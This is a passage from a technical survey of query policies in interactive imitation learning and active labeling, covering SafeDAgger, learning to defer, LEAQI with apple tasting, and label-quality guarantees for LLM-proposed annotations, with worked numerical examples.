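Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger can inherit much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually, because the agent eventually drives all the time, as in DAgger. But once τ is high enough for that, a correct classifier marks no state unsafe, so step 4 adds no data. The argument therefore covers who drives but not which states get labeled. They kept τ fixed in their experiments.

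### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in the racing simulator TORCS, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that read the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly from the simulator. It followed its lane, changed lanes to pass slower cars, or braked. Unlike a human driver, it could respond at any moment without tiring or needing time to take the wheel. With τ = 0.0025, 77.7% of the training frames were safe for the first agent.

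In the tests, each car drove up to three laps per track. The first agent, which had only copied the expert's driving, drove poorly alone but perfectly with the classifier and expert as backup. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it. That share fell with each round of SafeDAgger, and after three rounds the agent drove perfectly alone. DAgger's agent improved more slowly, and its need for the expert also fell more slowly.

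Both methods added the same number of training examples: 30,000 in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. DAgger drew its examples at random from up to 390,000 states per round, so the result is evidence that the classifier picked more useful states than random sampling did. Zhang and Cho suspect a curriculum effect, in which the examples get harder as the agent improves. They don't report how often the classifier missed a disagreement. They judge from sample images that it mainly reacted to other cars and sharp curves.

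A later comparison was less favorable to SafeDAgger. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) tested several query rules on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. Every method received 20 expert demonstrations beyond the initial ones. Averaged over the ten settings, agents trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 86.5% of test runs, compared with 86.8% for ThriftyDAgger and 88.5% for EnsembleDAgger. On the eight robot settings, SafeDAgger averaged 86.3% and a newer method, Diff-DAgger, averaged 92.3%. Diff-DAgger trains no classifier and asks the expert for help when the agent's own per-step training loss stays high.

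Khanal and colleagues also ran a control that corrected one randomly chosen failed run in each round. It reached 82.3% on a block-pushing task, compared with 82.0% for SafeDAgger, and 80.0% on a door-opening task, compared with 82.4%. The control had an advantage because it used information about which runs had failed. Still, SafeDAgger gained little from choosing when to ask, perhaps because its classifier had so little training data. The agents started with only 4 to 20 demonstrations, far fewer examples than in the driving experiment.

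### Why predicting disagreement may be easier than acting

Zhang and Cho argue that a classifier can recognize mistakes the agent itself can't avoid, mainly because the classifier has a simpler task. The agent must find the right steering value for every image, while the classifier only has to separate states the agent handles well from those it doesn't. It might learn, for example, that the agent copes on empty roads but not on crowded ones. The agent can then ask for help when it is behind a slow truck, without knowing whether the expert would brake or change lanes.

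They also argue that training on separate data makes the classifier more robust in unfamiliar states. This argument is less convincing for the first classifier, because its training data and the agent's were both recorded while the expert drove. Neither dataset contains many views from the edge of the road, so the classifier may be as unreliable there as the agent.

The classifier's inputs also limit what it can detect. In SafeDAgger, the classifier is a small network that takes the output of the agent's last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing. This takes little compute, but the classifier can't tell wet asphalt from black ice if that layer has discarded the difference. Danesh and colleagues found that raw observations usually work better than the agent's internal signals, which is consistent with this limit. Some disagreements also depend on facts that only the expert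 can see, such as a car outside the camera's view. The classifier can at best learn how often these disagreements occur in similar-looking states.

### Labels go stale when the agent changes

A disagreement label describes one version of the agent, so retraining can make it wrong. Suppose the old agent steered 0.10 at a bend where the expert steered 0.18, and the state was labeled unsafe. After retraining, the agent steers 0.17. The squared deviation is now only 0.0001, but a classifier trained on the old label will still make the agent ask for help. If retraining on crowded roads instead makes the agent worse on an empty bend, a classifier trained on the old "safe" label will wrongly predict agreement there.

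SafeDAgger avoids this by storing the expert's actions as well as the labels. The expert's action at the bend is still 0.18, so the algorithm can run the new agent on the stored image and compare again without another query. The classifier would need retraining even if no label changed, because its inputs come from inside the agent. A deployed agent has the same problem if someone updates it without retraining its classifier.

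Relabeling helps only with states the algorithm has stored. After the first round, SafeDAgger adds only states that the classifier marked unsafe, so states wrongly marked safe never enter the data. This is one-sided feedback, in which the learner gets the correct label only after querying the expert.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* introduces AIM, which makes relabeling part of the loss. AIM learns a score for each state-action pair. In states the expert has labeled, the target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the agent's current action if the two differ by more than a set limit. Every update uses the agent's latest action, so the score can fall soon after the agent improves. A second loss term passes high scores back to earlier states, which lets the agent ask before it makes a mistake.

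In a driving simulator, agents trained with AIM completed 82% of test drives with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the second term, AIM's success rate fell to 57%. The expert was a trained neural network, so the study doesn't show how AIM works with people. AIM sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in states the agent has controlled, so even a skilled agent may still ask for help occasionally.

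### Choosing the threshold

A low τ makes the classifier flag small differences, which catches more errors but causes more needless queries. In an invented example with 1,000 states, the agent's action would do harm in 50 of them.

| | τ = 0.0025 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action, agent asks | 45 | 35 |
| Harmful action, agent does not ask | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless action, agent asks | 175 | 45 |
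| Harmless action, agent does not ask | 775 | 905 |

Suppose each missed error carries a penalty of 20, each query carries a penalty of 1, and the expert is always right. The total penalty for queries and missed errors is then 220 + 100 = 320 at the lower τ and 80 + 300 = 380 at the higher τ, so the lower one is better. If the penalty per query is 2, the totals are 540 and 460, and the higher τ is better. The two are equally good when the penalty per query is about 1.43.

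The designer must also choose how likely a disagreement has to be before the agent asks. A cutoff of 50% gives equal weight to a missed disagreement and a needless query. If a disagreement is 20 times as bad as a query and the expert is always right, the break-even rule puts the cutoff at 5%. Changing this cutoff doesn't require retraining, but changing τ does, because it changes the labels.

### Disagreement is not the same as danger

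Even with a perfect disagreement classifier, the agent would ask some needless questions, because the agent and expert may pass an obstacle on different sides and both be right. A small difference can also cause a crash, which is why EnsembleDAgger argues against any fixed threshold τ.

In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small language model differs from a large one. The agent had 1.5 billion parameters and the expert had 32 billion, and both came from DeepSeek's R1 family. The researchers took 7.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) written by the expert and checked which token the agent would have written at each point. The agent's token differed 10.8% of the time.

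Many of these differences were trivial, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find the ones that mattered, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence from the small model's token, then had a third model compare the result with the original. The difference changed the meaning or reasoning at 4.9% of all tokens, less than half of the disagreements.

They then trained a classifier to predict these consequential differences from the small model's internal features, its output scores and the token it proposed. When the predicted probability exceeded a cutoff, the large model replaced the token. They set the cutoff after training, to reach a chosen level of use of the large model. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the results were:

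| System | Problems solved | Tokens from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 12% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on all disagreements | 40% | 14.4% |
| Classifier trained on consequential differences | 55% | 12.4% |
| Large model alone | 57% | 100% |

The classifier trained on all disagreements used the large model slightly more often but solved about nine fewer of the 60 problems, presumably because it often queried the large model over harmless differences. This is strong evidence for labeling disagreements by their consequences, although it rests on a small number of problems. The training text also came entirely from the large model, while in use the small model writes most of the text. DAgger was designed to address this kind of mismatch, but the mismatch doesn't seem to have done much harm here.

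Labeling by consequences was practical because a computer can continue a sentence from either token with little computation. A robot can't easily try both actions from the same state, so some robotics researchers train classifiers to predict failure instead. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) did this for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their classifier takes as input four measures of uncertainty for each token the model outputs. They compared labels from an expert, who marked every step at which the robot's action did not advance the task, with labels that recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

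| Query rule | Steps with a request, failed attempts | Steps with a request, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step labels | 47.2% | 4.7% |
| Classifier, outcome labels | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Threshold on entropy | 11.8% | 3.1% |

With step labels, the robot asked far more often when it was failing, but it also made the most needless requests. Outcome labels take less work to collect and produced the fewest needless requests, but they don't show which step went wrong. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that the step labels are subjective, because people can disagree about what counts as progress.

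*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a classifier that also predicts the type of failure. When its score crosses a threshold, the robot pauses, and the predicted type determines the correction. In one demonstration, a simulated robot would have put a mug on the table instead of a shelf, but it completed the task after such a correction. An expert who is told the predicted type of failure has more information than one who receives only a request for help.

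### Predicting disagreement among doctors

Disagreement can also arise among the experts themselves. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to find patients whose doctors were likely to disagree. The data were photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. If a share p(k) of doctors gives grade k, the disagreement score is

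U = 1 − Σ p(k)²,

which is the probability that two grades drawn at random from this distribution differ. If two doctors give grade 2 and one gives grade 3, U is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.44.

One way to predict U is to train a model to predict the distribution of grades, then apply the formula to its output. Raghu and colleagues proved that this method is biased when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients' photographs look identical, but their medical histories differ. All doctors give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3, so the true disagreement is 0 for both. A model given only the photograph predicts a 50% chance of each grade, and the formula gives 0.5. A model trained directly on the disagreement scores learns to predict 0.

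The direct method also did slightly better on real patients. The direct model had an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best two-step model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-disagreement case above a randomly chosen low-disagreement one. Raghu and colleagues then used a smaller set of images, each of which three doctors had discussed until they agreed on a grade, and predicted where the majority of individual grades would differ from this consensus. The best direct model reached 81.0% and the best two-step model 79.0%.

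For an agent, this result supports training on disagreement itself instead of deriving it from confidence. However, a high U suggests that any single expert is more likely to be wrong, which raises q in the break-even rule. It doesn't mean that the agent and expert will differ. When U is high, asking one doctor may be worth less than usual, and asking several may be worth more.

### Learning to defer

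SafeDAgger treats the expert's action as correct. Learning to defer drops this assumption, and it trains the agent and the query policy together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied classification tasks in which each training example has an input x, a true label y and the expert's label m. The system consists of a classifier h, which plays the agent's part, and a rule r. If r(x) = 0, the classifier decides, and if r(x) = 1, the expert does. The loss is

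L(h, r) = E[1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}],

where E is the average over examples, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. It counts the mistakes of whichever one decides. The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier, which is the break-even rule with free queries. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a more general version, in which deferring costs α · 1{m ≠ y} + β. With α = 1 and β = c/L, where L is now the loss per error, the best rule is again to ask when p exceeds q + c/L.

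This loss is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one. A single network gives a score to each possible label and one more to "defer", and a softmax turns the scores into shares P. The training loss for one example is

−ln P(y) − 1{m = y} ln P(defer).

The first term rewards predicting the true label. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples the expert got right. Suppose the likelier of two labels is correct 70% of the time, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the likelier label gets a share of 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37, the other label gets 0.3/1.9 ≈ 0.16, and deferring gets 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47. Deferring has the largest share, so the system asks the expert.

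Training the two parts together helps when the classifier can't learn everything. Suppose it can only separate classes with a straight line, and the data contain two groups that need different lines. If the expert is perfect on the larger group, the classifier should concentrate on the smaller one. Trained alone, it fits both groups badly. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing separately trained estimates of confidence. It had this advantage only with a version of the loss that ignores the true label wherever the expert is right. With the standard loss, the two methods did equally well.

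The benefit of joint training varied on real data. With 2,000 training images of ten kinds of object and an expert who was perfect on five of them, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. For detecting hate speech in tweets, the two methods were nearly equal. In another image test, the simulated expert made the same kinds of mistakes as human annotators and was right 95.2% of the time. Joint training reached 96.3% and separate training 95.1%, but because the loss didn't penalize queries, the jointly trained system deferred on 48% of images, compared with 21% for the separately trained one.

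The method is harder to apply to an agent that acts over many steps. It needs a true label separate from the expert's answer, and a driving agent rarely has one for each moment. It also treats every decision as independent, although a steering error changes the situations the car faces next. A classifier that has learned to leave some cases to the expert may also handle them badly if the expert is unavailable.

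*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work that extends learning to defer to several experts, missing expert labels and changing conditions. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes a related query policy for agents that carry out tasks on websites. When an agent fails a task, the policy uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve it. The agent can then avoid asking for help on tasks that the teacher would also fail, which a classifier trained only on disagreement cannot identify.

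## Heuristic proposals and the difference classifier

SafeDAgger's classifier compares the agent with the expert. Many labeling tasks also have a third source of answers, a heuristic such as a dictionary, a list of names or a hand-written rule. Getting a proposed label from a heuristic takes almost no effort, but the label is often wrong. A difference classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the heuristic's proposal, and the expert checks only the proposals that the classifier flags.

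These methods work during training, so a query adds a label to the data but doesn't save the agent from a mistake. One advantage over SafeDAgger is that the heuristic and the expert stay the same while the agent learns, so a recorded difference between them is still valid after the agent retrains.

### The resident and the physician

The difference classifier comes from *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015). Their setting is ordinary classification, where each item is classified independently of the others. In their example, a physician gives reliable but expensive labels for medical images, and a medical resident gives cheap labels that are sometimes wrong. The resident can make mistakes on any image, including easy ones. The aim is to learn a classifier that predicts the physician's labels nearly as well as the best available classifier, with as few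 queries to the physician as possible.

An obvious method is to train a difference classifier on images that both the physician and the resident have labeled, then ask the physician where it predicts a difference and the resident everywhere else. Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that this can lead to the wrong classifier however much data it collects. Suppose the resident always overlooks a condition present in 2% of images, and the difference classifier fails to predict a difference on them. Every image with the condition then enters the training data labeled healthy, and collecting more images repeats the error. If the difference classifier instead predicts a difference where there is none, the needless question to the physician wastes money but still produces a correct label.

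They therefore train the difference classifier to avoid missed differences first and to save queries second. If h(x) = 1 means that the classifier predicts a difference on item x, the training problem is

minimize P(h(x) = 1), subject to P(h(x) = 0 and the two labels differ) ≤ η,

where η is a small limit that shrinks as the learner aims for higher accuracy. For example, suppose the resident is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images. Classifier A flags 150 images and misses 8 of the resident's errors. Classifier B flags 60 and misses 30. B makes fewer mistakes in total (30 missed errors and 40 needless flags, against 8 and 108), so ordinary training would choose it. With a limit of 10 missed errors, the algorithm has to choose A.

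Training such a classifier also takes physician labels, and Zhang and Chaudhuri reduce their number by training it only on the images where it is needed. Their learner keeps track of all the classifiers that still fit the data well. If these classifiers agree on an image, the learner infers the label without querying a labeler. The difference classifier only has to be accurate on the images where they disagree. If those make up 10% of the total, training it takes roughly a tenth as many physician labels. The region of disagreement shrinks as learning proceeds, so the algorithm trains a new difference classifier in each round.

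The savings depend on which images the resident mislabels. If the errors are mostly on borderline images, the method saves queries early on but few later, when only borderline images remain in dispute. If the resident is always wrong, the classifier flags every image and saves no queries. In the worst case, the number of physician labels grows at the same rate as without a resident. In a favorable case with linear classifiers and d input features, the main term in that number falls from d^1.5 to d, which is a factor of ten for 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

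All this assumes that some available difference classifier can recognize the resident's mistakes. If the resident mislabels images at random, nothing in an image indicates whether its label is wrong, and Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their method does poorly. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) drops this assumption and also covers random mistakes.

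### LEAQI's three stages

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) brought the difference classifier to imitation learning. Its algorithm, LEAQI (Learning to Query for Imitation), is a variant of DAgger for labeling text. The agent tags a sentence one word at a time, from left to right. The state consists of the sentence and the tags chosen so far, so an early mistake changes the states that follow.

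Their example is a sentence from the Wikipedia page on the computer scientist Clarence Ellis, which begins "After completing his Ph.D., Ellis worked at Bell Labs". The agent has to mark the names of people, organizations and places. The heuristic makes two errors:

| Word | Correct tag | Heuristic's tag | Would the expert disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ph.D. | none | person | yes |
| Ellis | person | none | yes |
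| Bell | organization | organization | no |
| Labs | organization | organization | no |

For each word, LEAQI goes through up to three stages.

1. If the agent is confident in its own tag, LEAQI usually collects no label, and the agent learns nothing from the word.
2. If the agent is unsure, the heuristic proposes a tag.
3. The difference classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree. If it predicts agreement, the heuristic's tag normally goes into the training data as if the expert had given it. If it predicts disagreement, the expert tags the word.

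Suppose the agent is unsure how to tag "Labs". The heuristic proposes "organization" and the classifier predicts that the expert would agree, so the agent gets a correct label without a query. For "Ellis", the heuristic proposes no tag. If the classifier predicts disagreement, the agent asks the expert, who supplies "person". If it predicts agreement, the agent doesn't ask and incorrectly learns that "Ellis" is not a name.

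The agent tags the whole sentence itself before LEAQI collects any labels. Mixing in the expert's tags, as some versions of DAgger do, would use up queries. Each expert answer gives the agent a training label and the difference classifier an example of whether the heuristic was right. Both models are retrained after each sentence. At the start, the difference classifier predicts disagreement everywhere, so the expert labels every word the agent is unsure about.

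### How confidence sets the chance of a label

The first stage uses a probability instead of a fixed threshold. LEAQI measures the margin z, here the gap between the scores of the agent's two best tags, and collects a label with probability

b / (b + z),

where b is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Brantley and colleagues settled on b = 0.5. With a margin of 0.1, the probability is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. With a margin of 4.5, it is 0.5/5 = 0.10. They write that the probability tends to zero when the agent is very uncertain, but their formula gives the opposite. As z approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, which is also what the method needs.

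Because the rule is random, even a confident agent sometimes gets a label. At a margin of 4.5, LEAQI would collect labels for about one in ten words, so it has some chance to correct confident mistakes. The right value of b depends on the scale of the scores. If they are probabilities, z cannot exceed 1, and with b = 0.5 the chance of a label never falls below a third.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

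Like SafeDAgger's classifier, the difference classifier gets one-sided feedback, because its predictions are checked only when it predicts disagreement and the expert answers. Wrongly predicting agreement does more harm in LEAQI, which adds the state to the training data with a wrong label, than in SafeDAgger, which leaves the state out.

Suppose the classifier judges 1,000 proposals, predicts that the expert would agree with 900, and is wrong about 45 of those. Its records cover only the 100 proposals that reached the expert. If the expert agreed with 40 of them, the only recorded mistakes are 40 needless queries. Retraining on these records pushes the classifier to ask less often, even though its worst mistakes were the 45 proposals it should have sent to the expert.

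Spam filters have the same problem if users never open the spam folder. Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, notes that one-sided feedback can severely impair learners such as the perceptron, a simple classifier that changes only after an observed mistake.

More data doesn't fix the problem when the heuristic's errors follow a pattern. Random errors might partly cancel out over many examples, but a list of names that lacks "Ellis" will miss Ellis in every sentence, and an agent trained on its output will learn the same error.

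### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies one-sided feedback in general form. A learner must accept or reject each apple in a sequence, and finds out whether an apple was good only by accepting it. For a difference classifier, accepting an apple means asking the expert, and the apples worth accepting are the proposals that the expert would correct.

The remedy is to taste some of the apples that the learner would reject. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a short proof of how many. Suppose a classifier that always saw the truth would miss at most M₋ disagreements and make at most M₊ needless queries before it had learned the task. Under one-sided feedback, it makes T decisions and overrules each prediction of agreement with probability p. This has two costs:

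- The random checks add at most pT needless queries.
- Each missed disagreement comes to light with probability p, so the classifier misses up to about 1/p of them for each one it catches. It has to catch at most M₋, which makes about M₋/p misses.

The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where both terms equal √(TM₋). The total number of mistakes is then at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋). With T = 10,000 and M₋ = 4, the classifier should check 2% of predicted agreements. It would make up to 200 extra queries and miss about 200 disagreements.

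Part of this cost is unavoidable. Suppose the heuristic is right about every word in an unlimited vocabulary except one, and the classifier does not know which. If it always saw the right answer, it could predict agreement every time and find the exception after a single mistake. With one-sided feedback, Raman and colleagues proved that the worst case is at least √T/8 expected mistakes over T words, or 12.5 for 10,000 words. In the opposite case, where the expert would correct every word but one, the classifier can ask every time and find the exception after one needless query.

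Checking at random can be wasteful in practice. Sculley found that apple tasting may request more labels than a learner needs to perform well, and used active-learning methods to request fewer. More recently, *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* describes a method that uses the uncertainty of each prediction to decide when to explore.

### LEAQI's checking rule

The formula √(M₋/T) requires numbers that a designer rarely knows in advance. LEAQI uses an apple-tasting algorithm called STAP, which replaces them with running counts. It sends a predicted agreement to the expert anyway with probability

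√((m + 1)/t),

where t is the number of expert answers so far and m is the number of mistakes the classifier made on them. With m = 3 and t = 100, the probability is √0.04 = 20%. The rate falls as correct predictions accumulate and rises with each new mistake.

LEAQI keeps separate counts for each tag the heuristic can propose. In named entity recognition, most words are not names, so the heuristic usually proposes "none" and the expert usually agrees. A classifier can therefore look accurate by predicting agreement whenever the heuristic proposes "none", but it would miss "Ellis" and every other name not on the list. Brantley and colleagues found they had to check common proposals more often.

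They did this by changing the random draw. STAP draws a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and asks the expert if the number is at most √((m + 1)/t). LEAQI draws it from a Beta(1 − w, 1) distribution, where w is the share of the expert's answers that concerned this heuristic tag. The larger w is, the smaller the numbers tend to be. The probability of a check becomes

((m + 1)/t)^((1 − w)/2).

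| Mistakes m | Expert answers t | Plain STAP | Rare tag (w = 10%) | Common tag (w = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 20% | 23% | 72% |
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 13% | 63% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 40% |

For a common tag, the rate at which LEAQI checks predicted agreements falls very slowly. Even after 10,000 expert answers without a mistake, LEAQI would still check 40% of the agreements it predicts. The difference classifier can therefore save only a limited share of queries on such tags, and much of the saving has to come from words the agent is already confident about.

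These figures follow Brantley and colleagues' prose description. Their pseudocode uses conflicting signs for agreement and disagreement and, taken literally, would sometimes accept the heuristic's tag when the classifier predicts that the expert would reject it.

### Three tests on text

Brantley and colleagues tested LEAQI on three tasks with very different heuristics. In the table, precision is the share of the heuristic's proposed names or phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the true names or phrases that it finds, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two.

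| | Named entities | Keyphrases | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | English | English, scientific | Modern Greek |
| Training examples | 14,987 | 2,809 | 1,662 |
| Possible tags | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Heuristic | list of names from Wikipedia | program that ranks words by their links to other words | small dictionary from Wiktionary |
| Precision / recall | 88% / 27% | 20% / 44% | not applicable |
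| Overall quality | F-score 41% | F-score 27% | covers 10% of words, 67% of them correctly |

The name list is usually right when it proposes a name, but it misses most names. The keyphrase program finds a larger share of the keyphrases, but four out of five of its proposals are wrong. The dictionary assigns the tag "other" to the 90% of words it doesn't cover.

The agent and the difference classifier both used features from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained only a final layer. The expert was a program that always returned the best tag, and the researchers measured the use of the expert by the number of words it tagged. Each method went through the data once. The researchers tested it on separate data every 1,000 words and averaged the results over three runs.

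The experiments compared LEAQI with plain DAgger, which asks the expert about every word, and with ActiveDAgger, which has no heuristic and asks the expert whenever the agent is unsure. They also tested both baselines with the heuristic's tag as an extra input, to check whether an agent could learn for itself when to trust the heuristic.

LEAQI made the fewest queries on all three tasks. Asking only when unsure was enough to beat plain DAgger on every task, by a wide margin on keyphrases and a small one on named entities. On keyphrases and parts of speech, LEAQI also made better use of the heuristic than the agents that received it as an input.

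On named entities, LEAQI learned quickly but never quite reached the F-score of ActiveDAgger, even though Brantley and colleagues had tuned the difference classifier's settings on this task. They think the classifier became too confident too soon, especially when the heuristic proposed "none", and they suspect a mismatch between the development and test data. False agreement is also most likely on this task, because the heuristic misses 73% of names and each miss looks like an ordinary word.

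Two further experiments each changed one part of LEAQI. Without apple tasting's random checks, the agent learned faster on named entities and keyphrases but ended with a substantially lower F-score. The early gain makes sense because the agent received many labels for few queries, but those labels contained the heuristic's errors, and no later feedback removed them. On these two tasks, using a difference classifier without random checks was worse than using no difference classifier.

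Apple tasting made no difference on parts of speech. The dictionary's errors may have been easy to spot, because a proposal of "other" is nearly always wrong and a classifier can learn that from a few answers.

The other experiment replaced the heuristic with one that chose tags at random. LEAQI then did no worse than ActiveDAgger on any task, because the difference classifier had plenty of evidence against the random heuristic and soon learned to send nearly everything to the expert. The list of names, which was usually right about "none", led to lasting errors because the classifier had very little evidence against it.

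### Where the method stops helping

With only two possible tags, the difference classifier's task is as hard as the agent's. If the heuristic proposes "keyphrase" and the expert would disagree, the right answer must be "not a keyphrase". A perfect difference classifier would therefore solve the task, and Brantley and colleagues expect difference classifiers to be less useful in such cases. LEAQI still saved queries on their keyphrase task, which had only two tags. An imperfect classifier can be useful if it recognizes some of the proposals that are safe to accept.

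The number of tagged words also understates the expert's work, because the expert has to read a sentence before tagging any of it. Suppose reading a 25-word sentence takes 10 seconds and each tag takes 2. Tagging every word then takes 60 seconds and tagging five takes 20, so 80% fewer labels saves only 67% of the time. The saving would be smaller if the five words came from five different sentences.

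Brantley and colleagues show that LEAQI keeps DAgger's guarantee if its sampling rule and difference classifier work well, but they don't prove how many queries this takes. Text labeling is also a lenient test, since one mistake does less damage than in a task like driving, where a single steering error can cause a crash. One wrong tag in a 25-word sentence adds at most 4 percentage points to the share of wrong tags if the expert labels the rest.

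### When a language model makes the proposals

Language models now often serve as the heuristic. They propose labels for a whole dataset, and people review some of them. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the most common approach is to send people the items the model is least confident about. The paper cites earlier work that reported savings of 50% to 96% from this approach.

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model in place of a trained difference classifier. One model labels each item, and another, called the criticizer, estimates the probability that the label is wrong. Neither needs extra training. People then review as many items as the budget allows. Under one of the paper's rules, the chance of a review is proportional to the estimated probability of error. If people can review 100 of 1,000 items and the estimates add up to 150, an item with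 an estimate of 0.6 has a 40% chance of review, and one with 0.03 has a 2% chance. People therefore still check some of the labels that are unlikely to be wrong, as in apple tasting.

The criticizer usually worked best when it was a different model from the labeler, although models that judged their own labels came close. Asking the criticizer to reason step by step made human effort up to 22% more efficient. On most of the six text and image datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of models trained on human labels alone, while saving up to 90% of the human work. The labeling models date from 2024, so current ones may need less correction.

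Neither a confidence threshold nor a criticizer guarantees the quality of the labels that nobody reviews. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) provides this guarantee for non-expert labels from any source, including simple heuristics. The user chooses a maximum error rate ε for the whole dataset and a probability α of exceeding it.

1. The expert labels a random sample of m items, including ones with confident labels.
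2. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, the method counts the sampled items below it whose cheap label is wrong, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate this would cause in the full dataset.
3. It raises the cutoff until the bound exceeds ε. The expert labels everything at or above that point.

With α = 5%, a simple version of the bound is the sample's error rate plus 1.645 standard errors. Suppose the expert labels 400 items and ε is 5%. If 12 of the 400 are wrong and below the cutoff, the estimate is 3% and the bound is 4.4%, so the cutoff can rise. If 16 are wrong, the estimate is 4% and the bound is 5.6%, which exceeds ε.

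This guarantee holds even when the uncertainty scores are bad, but the expert then has to label more items. Candès and colleagues describe a model that is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and doubtful but always right on another. The expert would have to label nearly all of the second group, even though the model had already labeled it correctly. The guarantee also covers only the overall error rate. An error rate of 5% may be acceptable when the errors are scattered, but the same 5% could include every rare name in the dataset.

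*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the error rate among the cheap labels that the method accepts. This can be much stricter than limiting the error rate across the whole dataset. If a dataset has 10,000 items and the method accepts 6,000 cheap labels, a 5% limit allows 500 errors when it applies to the whole dataset, but only 300 when it applies to the accepted labels.

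The method starts with a small set of items that people have labeled and finds the ones the model got wrong. It accepts a new label only if the model is unusually certain compared with how certain it was on those mistakes. On a set of hard math problems with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method. The limit holds on average, so a single batch can exceed it.

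These guarantees are harder to apply to an agent that takes a sequence of actions. Huang and colleagues assume that the checked items and the new ones come from the same distribution. Candès and colleagues don't need that assumption, but their guarantee applies only to the collection they sampled from. An agent reaches different states after each round of training, so the expert would have to label a new random sample every time.

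Real experts may be swayed by the heuristic's proposal, a problem that LEAQI's simulated expert could not show. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that people who see a model's label become more confident but no faster, and tend to defer to the model's suggestion. If an expert defers to a wrong proposal, the difference classifier counts this as agreement and learns to rely on the heuristic in similar cases. Random checks would not reveal the error, because the expert's label is itself wrong. Asking the expert for a label before showing the proposal would avoid this.

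*Double Triangle Annotation* addresses this problem by having independent models label each item and using their agreement as the sign of quality. When the models disagree, people see both answers, so they have no single suggestion to defer to. But if all the models miss "Ellis", nobody will check the word.

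## Labels from hand-written rules, human interventions and hindsight

SafeDAgger and LEAQI get their labels by comparing the expert's answer with another answer. Labels for whether to ask can also come from hand-written rules, records of when people stepped in, or how earlier attempts turned out. Ideally, a query policy would learn how much asking improves the outcome of the task, but none of these labels measures that directly.

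### A teacher that can see the map

In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), Nguyen, Dey and colleagues trained an agent to find objects in simulated homes built from photographs of real ones. The agent gets an instruction such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms", sees through a single camera and has no map. When it asks for help, an advisor who knows the shortest route describes the next four actions, for example "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The agent must then carry out these directions itself. It can ask for help twice in a 20-step task.

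During training, a hand-written program decides when the agent asks. This help-requesting teacher marks a step as a moment to ask if any of these conditions holds:

1. The agent is more than 8 meters from the shortest path.
2. The agent is "confused", meaning that the entropy of its action probabilities is within 1.0 of the maximum.
3. The agent has stayed in the same place for the last nine steps.
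4. The agent has at least as many requests left as steps.
5. The agent is at a goal, but its most likely action is to move forward.

The agent learns to imitate these decisions from its camera image, its action probabilities, its internal features and its remaining budget. Conditions 1 and 5 depend on the map, so the agent can only learn to guess whether they hold. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed under each query policy.

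| Query policy | Homes seen in training | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Ask at the first steps until the budget runs out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Ask at random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Learned policy | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| Teacher | 52.3% | 35.0% |

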